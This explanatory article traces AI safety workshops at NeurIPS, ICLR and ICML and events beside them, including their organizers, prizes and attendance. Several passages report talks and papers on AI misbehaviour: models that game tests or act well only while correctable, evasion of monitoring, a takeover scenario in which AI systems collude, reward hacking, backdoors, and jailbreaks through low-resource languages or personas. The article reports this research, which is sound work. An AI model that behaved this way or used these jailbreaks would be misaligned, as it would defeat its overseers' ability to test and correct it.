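# AI safety workshops at machine learning conferences and their effect on mainstream researchers

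## Why hold AI safety workshops at machine learning conferences?

At AI safety workshops held at machine learning conferences, researchers present and discuss work on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Machine learning (ML), the study of programs that learn from data, underlies nearly all of today's AI. Its researchers publish mainly at a few large annual conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. Since 2022, people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe have run workshops at or beside these conferences in the hope that mainstream researchers, who made their careers and reputations outside the AI safety community, would take the risks seriously and work on them. The organizers call such efforts field-building, work to increase the number, quality or influence of people in a research field.

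AI safety covers harms of every size, up to existential risk (x-risk), the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alignment is the narrower problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, uses "ML safety" as an umbrella term for four areas. Its director Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H (2022), listed them when announcing that year's NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop: robustness to adversaries, monitoring for undesirable or unexpected behavior, alignment, and systemic safety, which means using ML to reduce wider risks in how people handle AI, for example in cyberdefense.

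### How a workshop gets onto the programme

An official workshop is a one-day or half-day meeting on a sub-area of ML, held as part of the conference's own programme. Volunteers propose workshops, and the conference selects among them. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) allows three pages for the topic, speakers, expected attendance and logistics, and two more for the organizers' credentials. Reviewers judge the importance and freshness of the topic, the room for discussion, the speakers, the experience and diversity of the team, and the reasons for holding the workshop now. The workshop chairs then choose the workshops by consensus, without adding up scores.

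For the December 2026 NeurIPS meeting, workshop proposals were due on 6 June and the chairs answered on 11 July. Successful teams then called for papers, with a suggested deadline in late August, and had to notify authors by 29 September. Authors of accepted papers present them in short talks or at posters, where they explain the work to anyone who stops. NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival, so they do not appear in the conference proceedings. They therefore count for little on a CV, but they let an author try an unfamiliar subject with little commitment and turn the result into a full conference paper later.

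Organizers may not give talks at their own workshop, and neither they nor their doctoral students may submit papers to it. A safety group whose workshop is accepted therefore has to fill most of the day with other people's work, which suits a group that wants to attract outsiders.

According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), the conference will provide each workshop with a room, microphones, a panel table, poster boards, live streaming and five full registrations. Organizers or their sponsors pay for catering and any extra furniture or equipment. NeurIPS does not cover travel for organizers or speakers, though some past workshops raised outside money to bring speakers in.

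Getting a workshop slot has become much harder. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reported 63 acceptances from 106 proposals, including the ML Safety Workshop on the virtual day. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals and spread them across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The table adds figures from *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Workshops* (Lin, Lourentzou and colleagues, 2023), *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* (Salim, Han and colleagues, 2024) and, for ICLR, *Workshops at ICLR 2025* (Sui, Alquier and colleagues).

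| Conference | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |

Between 2022 and 2026, the number of workshop proposals at NeurIPS more than quadrupled, while the number of slots grew by about 60%. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a regular presence at the conference. If a team's chance each year equalled the overall acceptance rate and the years were independent, its chance of getting three workshops in a row would be about 21% at the 2022 rate and about 1% at the 2026 rate. Strong teams with confirmed speakers surely do better, but a good record gives them no formal advantage, since Zamzmi and colleagues write that membership in a series "neither helps nor hinders".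 The chairs may also take only one or two workshops on overlapping topics, so safety proposals can end up competing with each other for places. A team can improve its chances by applying to several conferences. Three applications at the 2026 rate would yield at least one workshop a little more than half the time.

### Socials, unconferences and co-located events

An official workshop is one of several ways to gather people around a conference. The options differ mainly in who chooses the topic and who decides who can attend. At an official workshop, the conference approves the topic, the organizers pick the speakers and papers, and conference attendees decide for themselves whether to come.

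A social is an evening gathering on the official conference programme. NeurIPS (2026) asks for a one-page application from at least two organizers at different institutions, and a small committee led by the social chair selects the events. Each social has to be open to any registered attendee, should appeal to at least 150 to 200 people, and should feature conversation rather than research talks. The conference provides a room from 7 to 9 p.m. At NeurIPS (2022), David Krueger, Orpheus Lummis and Joshua Clymer ran an ML Safety social as a loosely structured meetup on topics such as interpretability and threat models.

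At an unconference, the participants supply the sessions. Lummis also organized one in 2022 with Mauricio Luduena, in partnership with the Center for AI Safety. Their announcement, *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022), invited people to lead half-hour discussions or give ten-minute talks near the New Orleans convention center on the Monday of the conference. The event was private and free, had room for 100 people, and required an application.

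A co-located event is a separate meeting held near the conference at about the same time. Its hosts control both the programme and who attends. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025), for example, took place on 1–2 December, next to that year's NeurIPS, and had its own programme committee. Its host, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, runs its events by invitation. Researchers can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form* but are told not to expect a reply. The conference takes no responsibility for such meetings. NeurIPS (2025) told attendees that it neither authorizes nor endorses any event missing from its website.

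A workshop open to all conference attendees can draw in a curious student or a sceptic who happens to pass by, but the people most likely to attend already care about safety. Hosts of a separate, invitation-only event can seek out senior researchers who would never drop in on a safety session. However, they lose the conference's endorsement and have to pay for everything themselves.

### The argument for going to mainstream researchers

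*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 sequence of forum posts by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, sets out the reasoning behind this strategy. The reasoning has several steps, some better supported than others.

The first reason is the expertise of ML researchers, who have solved many technical problems, from poker to protein folding. Hendrycks and Woodside argue that these researchers could solve many safety problems too, once someone had turned those problems into measurable goals. They also think that theory offers little guidance in deep learning, the branch of ML that uses large neural networks, so progress depends on people who are very good at running experiments. Such people are rare. Hendrycks and Woodside found that, among everyone with a first-author paper at a top conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to such papers. If citations are a fair guide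 to influence, persuading a few of these people could matter more than persuading a hundred others.

This step needs evidence that the skill carries over to safety, but the two authors themselves give a reason to doubt that it does. They observe that most researchers who led the field before deep learning did not lead it afterward, and conclude that nobody should expect, by default, a person with great impact in one area to have it in another. A leading image recognition researcher who turns to alignment might be an ordinary alignment researcher.

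Professors also train doctoral students, who usually work on what their advisor works on. One professor who takes up safety may therefore bring in several younger researchers, some of whom will later have students of their own. Hendrycks and Woodside regret that so few people worked on safety in 2009, since more of them would have meant more professors in the field by 2022. But they add that an advisor's topics usually depend on the advisor's grants, and that some grants, such as those from the US defense research agency DARPA, leave little freedom. A professor who is persuaded by a workshop but has no funding for safety research may therefore change nothing. Testing whether professors bring their students into safety would require comparing what the students worked on before and after their advisor took an interest.

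Another reason to hold workshops is to influence the field's standards, which established researchers shape by reviewing papers and building the benchmarks used to measure progress. Hendrycks went through the NeurIPS 2021 papers by hand and judged about 2% of them relevant to safety; he and Woodside wanted more than 30%. They expected new methods to replace old ones every few years, but datasets, research communities and a culture of safety to last, which would favor investing in the community before any particular technique. However, they also say that papers which appear only at workshops have little impact, so any effect of a single workshop on the field's standards would have to come through later papers at the main conference.

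The last step in the argument is that researchers listen more to papers and peers than to appeals from outside. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that the safety community had complained a lot and contributed few good papers, which made it unpopular, and that many researchers dismissed talk of superintelligence as science fiction. They said this rested mostly on Hendrycks's own experience. A pilot study from late 2022 offers some independent support. Vael Gates and Collin Burns gave introductory readings on AI safety to 28 researchers drawn at random from authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021. The researchers preferred pieces written for an ML audience, which tended to come from ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. The sample was small, and researchers who like an article may not change their research. The study also did not compare reading with meeting someone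 in person, which is what a workshop adds.

The same preference creates a dilemma for organizers. A workshop that keeps to respectable technical topics may attract many researchers without changing their views on existential risk, but discussing that risk openly may put off the people the organizers want to reach. In 2021 Hendrycks and three colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for academics. Hendrycks later explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk.

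Some safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Hendrycks and Woodside considered such work too risky to spread through a large research community, and they asked researchers to show with measurements that their safety methods did not also raise general capabilities. In their view, recruiting mainstream researchers is a good idea only if the recruits follow that rule.

### Safety events before 2022

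Hendrycks's announcement said the 2022 workshop was, "to our knowledge", the first at a top ML conference to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risks. Conference programmes had included safety for years by then, so the claim depends on its exact wording.

The strongest challenge comes from *Algorithms Among Us*, a six-hour symposium at NIPS 2015 on the societal impacts of machine learning, led by Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan. It was one of three symposia chosen that year, when the conference revived the format for longer sessions on questions of wide interest (*Machine Learning Futures 1*, 2016). *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) describes panels on near-term impacts, timelines to general AI and research priorities. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of Baidu, compared worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation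 on Alpha Centauri, although he agreed that somebody should work on long-term safety. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, recommended research on how to interrupt and contain advanced systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told the audience that a superintelligent AI would be the last invention humans ever have to make, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015). So prominent ML researchers had argued about superintelligence on the official programme seven years before the ML Safety Workshop, though at a symposium.

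Official workshops followed, including *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS in December 2017, organized by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. In their abstract, they asked how to build systems that reliably do what a user intends, and gave the example of learning agents that "hack" their reward by collecting it without doing the task. They did not mention existential risk there.

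ICLR hosted a Safe ML workshop in 2019. The workshop abstract, ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, covers safety problems in current systems and those that more advanced systems may make worse. Krakovna (2019), one of the organizers, wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. About 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, 5 dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. When organizers invite both communities, the larger one can easily fill the programme with work it was already doing.

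The SafeAI workshops were part of AAAI, a conference on artificial intelligence as a whole, so the claim doesn't cover them. The 2019 call for papers asked contributors to bridge short-term and long-term issues, but much of the day went to engineering. CSER's *SafeAI 2019* (2019), a page from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists talks on assured autonomy, robust motion planning and the verification of neural networks. SafeAI's *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2022) lists organizers from places as different as Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.

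The AI safety unconferences held beside NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019 do not count against the claim either, because they were private meetings. One participant, Adam Gleave, praised their small discussion groups. He later co-founded FAR.AI and sat on the programme committee in San Diego.

The claim is true if read narrowly. The official workshops of 2017 and 2019 dealt with long-term safety, but their abstracts did not list existential risk as a topic, though a speaker may well have raised it. The broader claim that nobody had debated the dangers of superintelligence on the programme of a top ML conference before 2022 would be false. The new element in 2022 was a call for papers that named existential risk and offered authors prize money for explaining how their work related to it.

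## Who ran the official workshops, and what did they ask of researchers?

The NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop met online on 9 December 2022, a week after the in-person workshops in New Orleans. NeurIPS's *Workshops* lists Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini as the organizers. Most of them had worked together before. In *ML Safety*, Hendrycks describes himself as a recent doctoral graduate of UC Berkeley, where Song and Steinhardt had advised him. Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which set out the research agenda the workshop was based on. Krakovna had co-organized the Safe ML workshop at ICLR in 2019. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* page lists the workshop among the Center's past projects, so a nonprofit that wanted recruits was working with academics whom ML researchers already knew.

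The organizers asked for papers in the four areas of ML safety:

- Robustness includes work on image classifiers, which should still recognize a stop sign after a vandal has put stickers on it.
- Monitoring includes anomaly detection and the search for Trojans, which make a neural network behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input.
- Alignment research includes work on corrigible agents, which let people correct them or switch them off.
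- Systemic safety includes forecasting tools that could help public servants make better decisions.

Much of this was already familiar to machine learning researchers. Adversarial examples had dominated the ICLR workshop in 2019, so organizers who put robustness first on their list could expect papers from people with no interest in existential risk. This suited Hendrycks, who said in a comment on the 2021 agenda that he wanted over a third of ML researchers to work on safety problems. Solving them would take thousands of people, far more than he could find in effective altruism, the small philanthropic movement where much of the early concern about AI risk arose, so he wanted to suggest problems that would build the community step by step.

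### Prizes for discussing existential risk

The organizers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. In the announcement, which he posted as Dan H, Hendrycks required these explanations to engage with existing arguments for existential risks or with strategies to reduce them. Under this wording, a sceptic who took the arguments seriously and rejected them could perhaps have won.

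The offer in the ML Safety Newsletter was slightly different. The money was for papers that discussed how they related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". This wording included disasters short of extinction but was less open to sceptics. The same issue advertised several technical competitions, including one that offered $50,000 for detecting Trojans, as much as the workshop offered for written arguments about risk.

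*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published that June, includes a questionnaire that shows what a full analysis could contain. In this "x-risk sheet", authors explain how they intend their work to reduce existential risk and which hazards or failure modes it affects directly. If the effect is indirect, they name the contributing factors that it changes. They also state whether the approach sacrifices a lot of general capability or economic usefulness. This matters because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that no single answer settles whether a piece of research is relevant.

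A completed sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) shows how indirect such reasoning can be. It argues that better forecasts could improve decisions and collective intelligence, that this would lower the risk of conflict, and that less conflict would reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons. Each step is plausible, but experiments on forecasting can test only whether the forecasts are good. A determined author could make a similar argument for much ML research. Writing down every step still has some value, because it helps readers find the weak one.

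Researchers could therefore take part in the workshop without changing their topic. Someone who worked on robustness could submit a robustness paper and compete for a best-paper award without addressing existential risk, or add an analysis of that risk to compete for the other prize. This made it easy to join, but a submission is poor evidence that a researcher changed direction. An author who read the arguments for the sake of the prize might have found them convincing, or might have treated the analysis as a formality.

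The organizers were also more cautious in front of the conference audience. Hendrycks discussed existential risk openly in his announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the NeurIPS listing, the organizers did not mention it, and wrote instead that "long-term and long-tail safety risks" would become more important as ML grew more capable. A researcher who knew the workshop only from the conference programme could have missed that the organizers were concerned with existential risk.

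One best-paper award went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, according to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. An agent trained this way may damage its surroundings while doing its task, because its reward includes no penalty for damage. To prevent such side effects while still letting the agent finish its task, they used measures of how much it had changed its environment. Side effects were already an established safety topic, since Krakovna had listed them among the subjects of the 2019 ICLR workshop. The award recognized good safety research, but it is not evidence that the workshop had drawn anyone into the field.

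The panel is better evidence that the workshop reached beyond the safety community. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion* (2022) lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh as the speakers. Sharon Li was known for work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, Bo Li for work on attacks and defenses, and Sadigh for work on robots that learn from people. These specialities roughly matched monitoring, robustness and alignment, so all three could speak about safety from within their own fields. However, the workshop was online, so people had little chance to meet by accident at a poster. Anyone who wanted to discuss safety in person at the conference had to go to the separate ML Safety social in New Orleans.

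### A neighboring workshop on present harms

Another online workshop on the same day, Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning, covered many of the same technical topics for different reasons. Its organizers were Huan Zhang, Linyi Li, Chaowei Xiao, Zico Kolter, Anima Anandkumar and Bo Li. In their description, TSRML (2022), they worried about the use of ML in areas such as healthcare, education and law, and pointed to models that discriminate against marginalized groups or leak personal information. They wanted to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness, ethics and game theory with the ML community.

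The two workshops differed more in their stated aims than in the work presented. In TSRML's *Schedule* (2022), four of the six contributed talks have robustness or adversarial training in their titles. The other two concern privacy and tools for explaining models, and none of the titles mentions fairness. Sadigh also gave a talk and joined the panel at TSRML, so two of the three ML Safety panellists took part in both workshops.

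An author could have sent the same paper on adversarial robustness to either workshop, perhaps changing only the introduction. Counting robustness papers is therefore a poor way to learn what concerned researchers. The clearest difference between the two workshops was the prize for discussing existential risk, since authors competing for it had to consider a reason for their work that they might never have thought about.

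### SoLaR: safety beside fairness and ethics

In 2023 a larger group covered both sets of concerns in one workshop, the first on Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR), held at NeurIPS on 16 December. It dealt with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists twelve organizers: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis. Krueger had helped run the ML Safety social a year earlier, and Blodgett was known for research on bias in language technology.

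The organizers said they wanted to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety", and they chose speakers to match. Diyi Yang spoke about cultural awareness in language technology, Deborah Raji about evaluating real-world harms, and Yejin Choi about privacy and conflicting moral values. Andy Zou discussed universal jailbreaks, pieces of text that get many models to ignore their safety training. Owain Evans asked whether language models can reason without writing out their steps, and the economist Anton Korinek covered both economic disruption and alignment. Sara Hooker questioned a panel of David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman.

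The best paper made a good case for bringing these subjects together. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. GPT-4 then gave usable help 79% of the time, but the attack worked far less often in more widely used languages. They blamed the uneven coverage of languages in safety training. In the past, they argued, poor coverage had mainly harmed speakers of those languages. Now anyone with a free translation tool could use it to get around the safeguards, which made it a security problem as well as a fairness problem.

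Swanand Kadhe and colleagues studied a technique that splits training data into separate parts, so that a developer who needs to remove some data can retrain only the part of the system that used it. They found that the technique can make a language model less fair, and proposed ways to correct the model's output afterwards. A safety researcher who had never considered fairness could miss this side effect.

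Most papers did not combine the two concerns. One team presented a dataset for detecting subtle misogyny, and another showed how to jailbreak models by giving them personas. Both papers belonged at a workshop on socially responsible language models, but a researcher could have presented either one without reconsidering the other subject.

SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) for its second workshop, held at NeurIPS on 14 December 2024, lists "safety, robustness, and alignment" as one of nine general topics, alongside bias and exclusion, privacy, and the treatment of the crowdworkers who label data. The organizers created separate tracks for technical and sociotechnical papers. The sociotechnical track, for disciplines such as philosophy, law and policy, had its own reviewers, so a philosopher's paper would not be rejected because an ML reviewer wanted more experiments. But the split also gave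 reviewers less reason to read submissions from the other track.

Papers could be up to five pages long, and authors could send the same work to ICLR 2025, so taking part required little extra work, as in 2022. The organizers also encouraged authors to add a "Social Impacts Statement" on the ethical aspects and future consequences of their work. This request was much less specific than that of the 2022 prize. The call did not mention existential risk, so an author could write a good statement about jobs or discrimination without considering whether advanced AI might escape human control.

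The third workshop took place in Montreal on 10 October 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models. SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) lists the same two tracks, page limit and optional statement as before. The organizers named three invited speakers, half as many as in 2023. According to SoLaR (2025), Yulia Tsvetkov spoke about the safety and ethics of AI agents in healthcare. Golnoosh Farnadi, who had co-organized a workshop on algorithmic fairness at NeurIPS in 2022, also spoke. David Duvenaud, one of the organizers of the 2017 workshop on aligned AI, gave a talk entitled "Alignment is Not Enough" about how institutions and states might seek power after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. His talk addressed very large risks, which the organizers never asked authors to address.

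The broad framing gave safety researchers a place on a programme that also attracted people who might have avoided a workshop on existential risk. Both groups could discuss failures they observed in existing models without first agreeing about the distant future. But the framing also required less of researchers, since someone who worked on fairness could attend all three workshops and learn a lot about jailbreaks without ever having to say what they thought of the case for existential risk. The focus on language models also left out much of the research on robots and other agents that the ML Safety Workshop had welcomed.

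### Safety topics at NeurIPS 2026

SoLaR placed governance in its sociotechnical track. ICML has also had separate workshops on technical AI governance, meaning technical methods that help people oversee and regulate AI.

SoLaR is not among the 102 workshops scheduled for NeurIPS on 11–13 December 2026. It had already moved to COLM in 2025, so its absence does not show that the series has ended. Its 2023 team would have been too large to apply, because NeurIPS allowed at most eight organizers per workshop for 2026. NeurIPS also barred anyone from joining more than two proposals. These limits make it harder to assemble a team with members from every community that a broad workshop is meant to attract.

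The titles of several accepted workshops clearly concern security, evaluation or the reliability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

| Subject | Workshop title, shortened in some cases | City |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Foundations of Language Model Security | Paris |
| Security | Secure and Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning | Atlanta |
| Security and agents | Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond | Sydney |
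| Agent reliability | Who Verifies the Agents? Toward Reliable Agent Development | Sydney |
| Agent reliability | Bridging Foundation Models and Reliable Agents | Sydney |
| Evaluation | Trustworthy AI Evaluation | Sydney |
| Evaluation | Can We Trust the Judge? | Atlanta |
| Evaluation | Evaluation of Interactive Agents | Atlanta |
| Evaluation | Grounded User Simulation for Model Evaluation and Training | Paris |

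Other titles mention interpretability and privacy, and one mentions "Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems". The word "safety" appears in only two of the 102 titles, and one of them is for a workshop on child safety. No title mentions existential risk. The closest is "AI & Science: Evolution or Extinction?", which seems to be about the future of science rather than of humanity.

Workshop titles are a weak guide to what people will discuss. The title of the 2022 event, "Workshop on Machine Learning Safety", didn't mention existential risk, but its organizers offered $50,000 for analyses of it. Some of the 2026 workshops may also discuss extreme risks. But a company that sells AI agents needs them to be secure and reliable whatever its staff think about extinction, so a long list of workshops on security and reliability does not show that ML researchers have accepted the safety community's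 reasons for studying these subjects.

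## Who organized and attended the Alignment Workshops?

The Alignment Workshop series began in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023, less than three months after the online ML Safety Workshop. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University organized the first event, and 80 people attended. FAR.AI now hosts the series but does not claim a role in organizing that event. Its *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* credits researchers from AI companies and universities, without naming them.

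Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, opened the workshop. In *Opening Remarks* (2023), he said the intention was to get mainstream ML researchers "exposed to ideas in AI alignment". He blamed the AI winter, a long period of disappointing progress, for the gap between the two fields. Early alignment thinkers had asked what would happen once machines could do science and engineering on their own. ML researchers had struggled to make slow computers recognize handwritten digits, and had learned to expect little. Sutskever thought that by the late 2010s this pessimism was no longer useful.

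Sutskever kept to the basics because many ML researchers might never have heard them. A speech recognition system learns from transcripts that people understand well, so its designers have a good idea of what it will do. A language model learns from a huge amount of internet text, and nobody knows exactly what it has picked up. Sutskever's example was Sydney, the Bing chatbot whose "colorful personality" had surprised its makers. Reinforcement learning is even harder to predict because it can find solutions that people would not think of and may not understand. Such solutions are welcome in a board game, but Sutskever worried about systems that creative acting in the real world.

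Six other main talks are online, all by people who already worked on safety. In *Aligning Massive Models*, Steinhardt (2023) tried to connect the failures of existing systems with those people feared in future ones. Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano explained how an AI system might mislead its makers and how this could lead to a takeover. Jan Leike of OpenAI, Chris Olah of Anthropic and Dan Hendrycks discussed research methods and directions.

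Many of the 19 lightning talks were by academics known for work outside alignment. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, argued for focusing on the medium term. Zico Kolter argued for having people check the output of language models by hand, and Percy Liang called for transparency and standards in evaluating them. Ellie Pavlick compared the concepts inside neural networks with human ones. Aleksander Madry presented his work on how training data shapes a model's behavior as a new approach to alignment, and Vincent Conitzer introduced his laboratory for cooperative AI. Scott Aaronson, best known for quantum computing but working on safety at OpenAI since 2022, spoke about hidden backdoors in language models.

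Most of these academics spoke about subjects close to their own research. Their talks are good evidence that they were willing to come and discuss alignment, but weak evidence that they shared Sutskever's concerns.

### Agreement and doubt in San Francisco

In *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra (2023) described a model that knows it is a model and understands how people train and test it. Such a model might behave well only as long as people could correct it. She asked the audience to imagine that, as models got larger, the number of examples of good behavior they needed to pass a safety test fell from tens of thousands to three. The same trend would appear if the models were only getting better at working out what their testers wanted, so a developer who concluded that large models are naturally safe could be mistaken.

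A member of the audience suggested keeping models from knowing whether they were in training. Cotra thought this worth trying but expected it to become difficult, because a widely used model would change the world in ways it could notice, and companies would want to give it more information to make it more useful. She presented this as speculation about future models. Less than three years later, at another workshop in the series, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that awareness of being tested had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025).

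Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, warned his listeners that his talk was "a little bit on the crazier end". He described a future in which AI systems run factories, write most code and monitor one another, because people no longer understand enough to monitor them. The other systems would stop a single rogue one, but similarly trained systems might share the same flaw, and each might join a revolt once it expected the others to join.

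The audience objected several times. One person said humanity already depended on machines, since many people would die today if the power grid failed. Christiano found this plausible but replied that his striking claim was that AI systems might want to take over. Another asked why a system would keep trying more and more dangerous things. Christiano agreed that a steady escalation was unlikely, because people would punish the early attempts. He did not know whether the system would then learn to behave or to misbehave only when nobody could catch it.

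A third person proposed building systems that remain uncertain about what people want and treat all human feedback as evidence of it. Christiano answered that the result would depend on what the system assumed at the start and how it interpreted the evidence. He put the probability of the outcomes he described in the "tens of percent", and expected that if the problem was real, experiments would provide clear evidence of it in advance.

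Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then at Google, was more doubtful. In his lightning talk, he argued that more intelligent agents behave less coherently, and ten days later he published an essay on the same idea. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) wrote that the usual story of AI takeover assumes a superintelligent machine would pursue one goal relentlessly, whereas people, apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, are a "hot mess" of conflicting aims.

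To test the idea, he asked colleagues to list 60 animals and other organisms, well-known people, institutions and ML models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behavior. Among living things, organizations and models alike, those ranked more intelligent tended to be ranked less coherent. He concluded that AI failures would probably look more like industrial accidents than a takeover.

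Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that this was a small pilot study of opinions. The raters often disagreed about coherence. He also noted that clever behavior may look incoherent to people who don't understand the plan behind it. He was "extremely glad" that others were working to prevent harm from AI, and he wanted more experiments and fewer long verbal arguments. He spoke again at the next workshop, this time about adversarial examples. A researcher could therefore support alignment research and keep attending the workshops while rejecting the argument that had led the organizers to invite outsiders.

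### Seven more workshops

FAR.AI hosted the second workshop, in New Orleans that December. Its co-founder Adam Gleave named Hendrycks as one of the co-organizers in his talk *AGI Safety* (2023). Gleave recalled sensing "a bit of hesitation" in San Francisco when Sutskever asked people to take AGI seriously. OpenAI released GPT-4 about two weeks after that speech, and Gleave thought its abilities had surprised many in the field.

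The dates in the table come from FAR.AI's *Past Events*. The attendance figures come from its accounts of the individual workshops: *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024), *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), and the San Diego and San Francisco accounts already mentioned.

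| Place | Date | Conference nearby | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | None | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Santa Cruz, California | 24–25 October 2024 | None | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | Over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | Over 300 |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | None | Over 200 |
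| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | Nearly 200 |

The attendance figures add up to nearly 1,400, but many people came more than once, so the number of individual attendees is lower. Five of the eight workshops were held alongside a major conference, so researchers who were already going didn't need a separate trip.

The series seems to be skipping NeurIPS in 2026, as it did in 2024. In mid-November, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed two upcoming meetings, both policy conferences, one in Brussels in February 2027 and one in Washington in April.

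Some gatherings around the workshops were much larger or less formal. Tan reported more than 500 guests at an evening social in New Orleans. Tan also reported about 250 researchers at an open social in Vienna and nearly 100 people at an unconference the next day. Conference visitors without a place at the workshop may have found it easier to meet safety researchers at these gatherings.

### Invitations, rules and money

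Since 2024, FAR.AI has worked with a small programme committee for each workshop. Dawn Song and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had both organized official NeurIPS workshops, helped with the Santa Cruz workshop, as did Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind. The San Diego committee included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto. FAR.AI listed Kimin Lee of KAIST in South Korea and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai on the committee for the 2026 Seoul workshop. Several of these people had spoken at earlier workshops. For example, Grosse had given a lightning talk in San Francisco and Lee had given one in Santa Cruz.

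Applicants to the London workshop described their background, their interest in alignment, what they hoped to achieve and whom they wanted to meet, according to *My First AI Safety Workshop* (Lim, 2026). Lim was a fellow of ERA:AI, a Cambridge programme for people entering AI safety that accepts fewer than 1% of applicants. Even among the fellows who applied to the workshop, only about 15% received an invitation. That rate comes from one small group, but it suggests that interest in safety was not enough to get in.

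According to FAR.AI's *London Alignment Workshop*, everything people said at the venue or wrote on the event's platforms was off the record by default. A participant could agree to let a journalist report a conversation, and speakers in the main room could put their talks on the record. Journalists could move around freely but had to wear press badges. The same default applied in Seoul.

Off-the-record rules make it easier for an employee of an AI company to discuss the company's problems, or for a professor to admit doubts about a fashionable argument. They also make it hard for outsiders to learn how participants responded. The San Francisco recordings are unusually useful because they include the audience's objections.

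FAR.AI's event pages list no budgets or ticket prices, so it is hard to say what the series costs or how much of that participants pay. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, recommended a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, or about $1,100 for each of the 149 participants. The full cost may have been higher if others contributed. Open Philanthropy also recommended grants to FAR.AI of $645,750 and $2.4 million, but these were for alignment research projects, so they do not show who paid for the later workshops.

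### Newcomers and regulars

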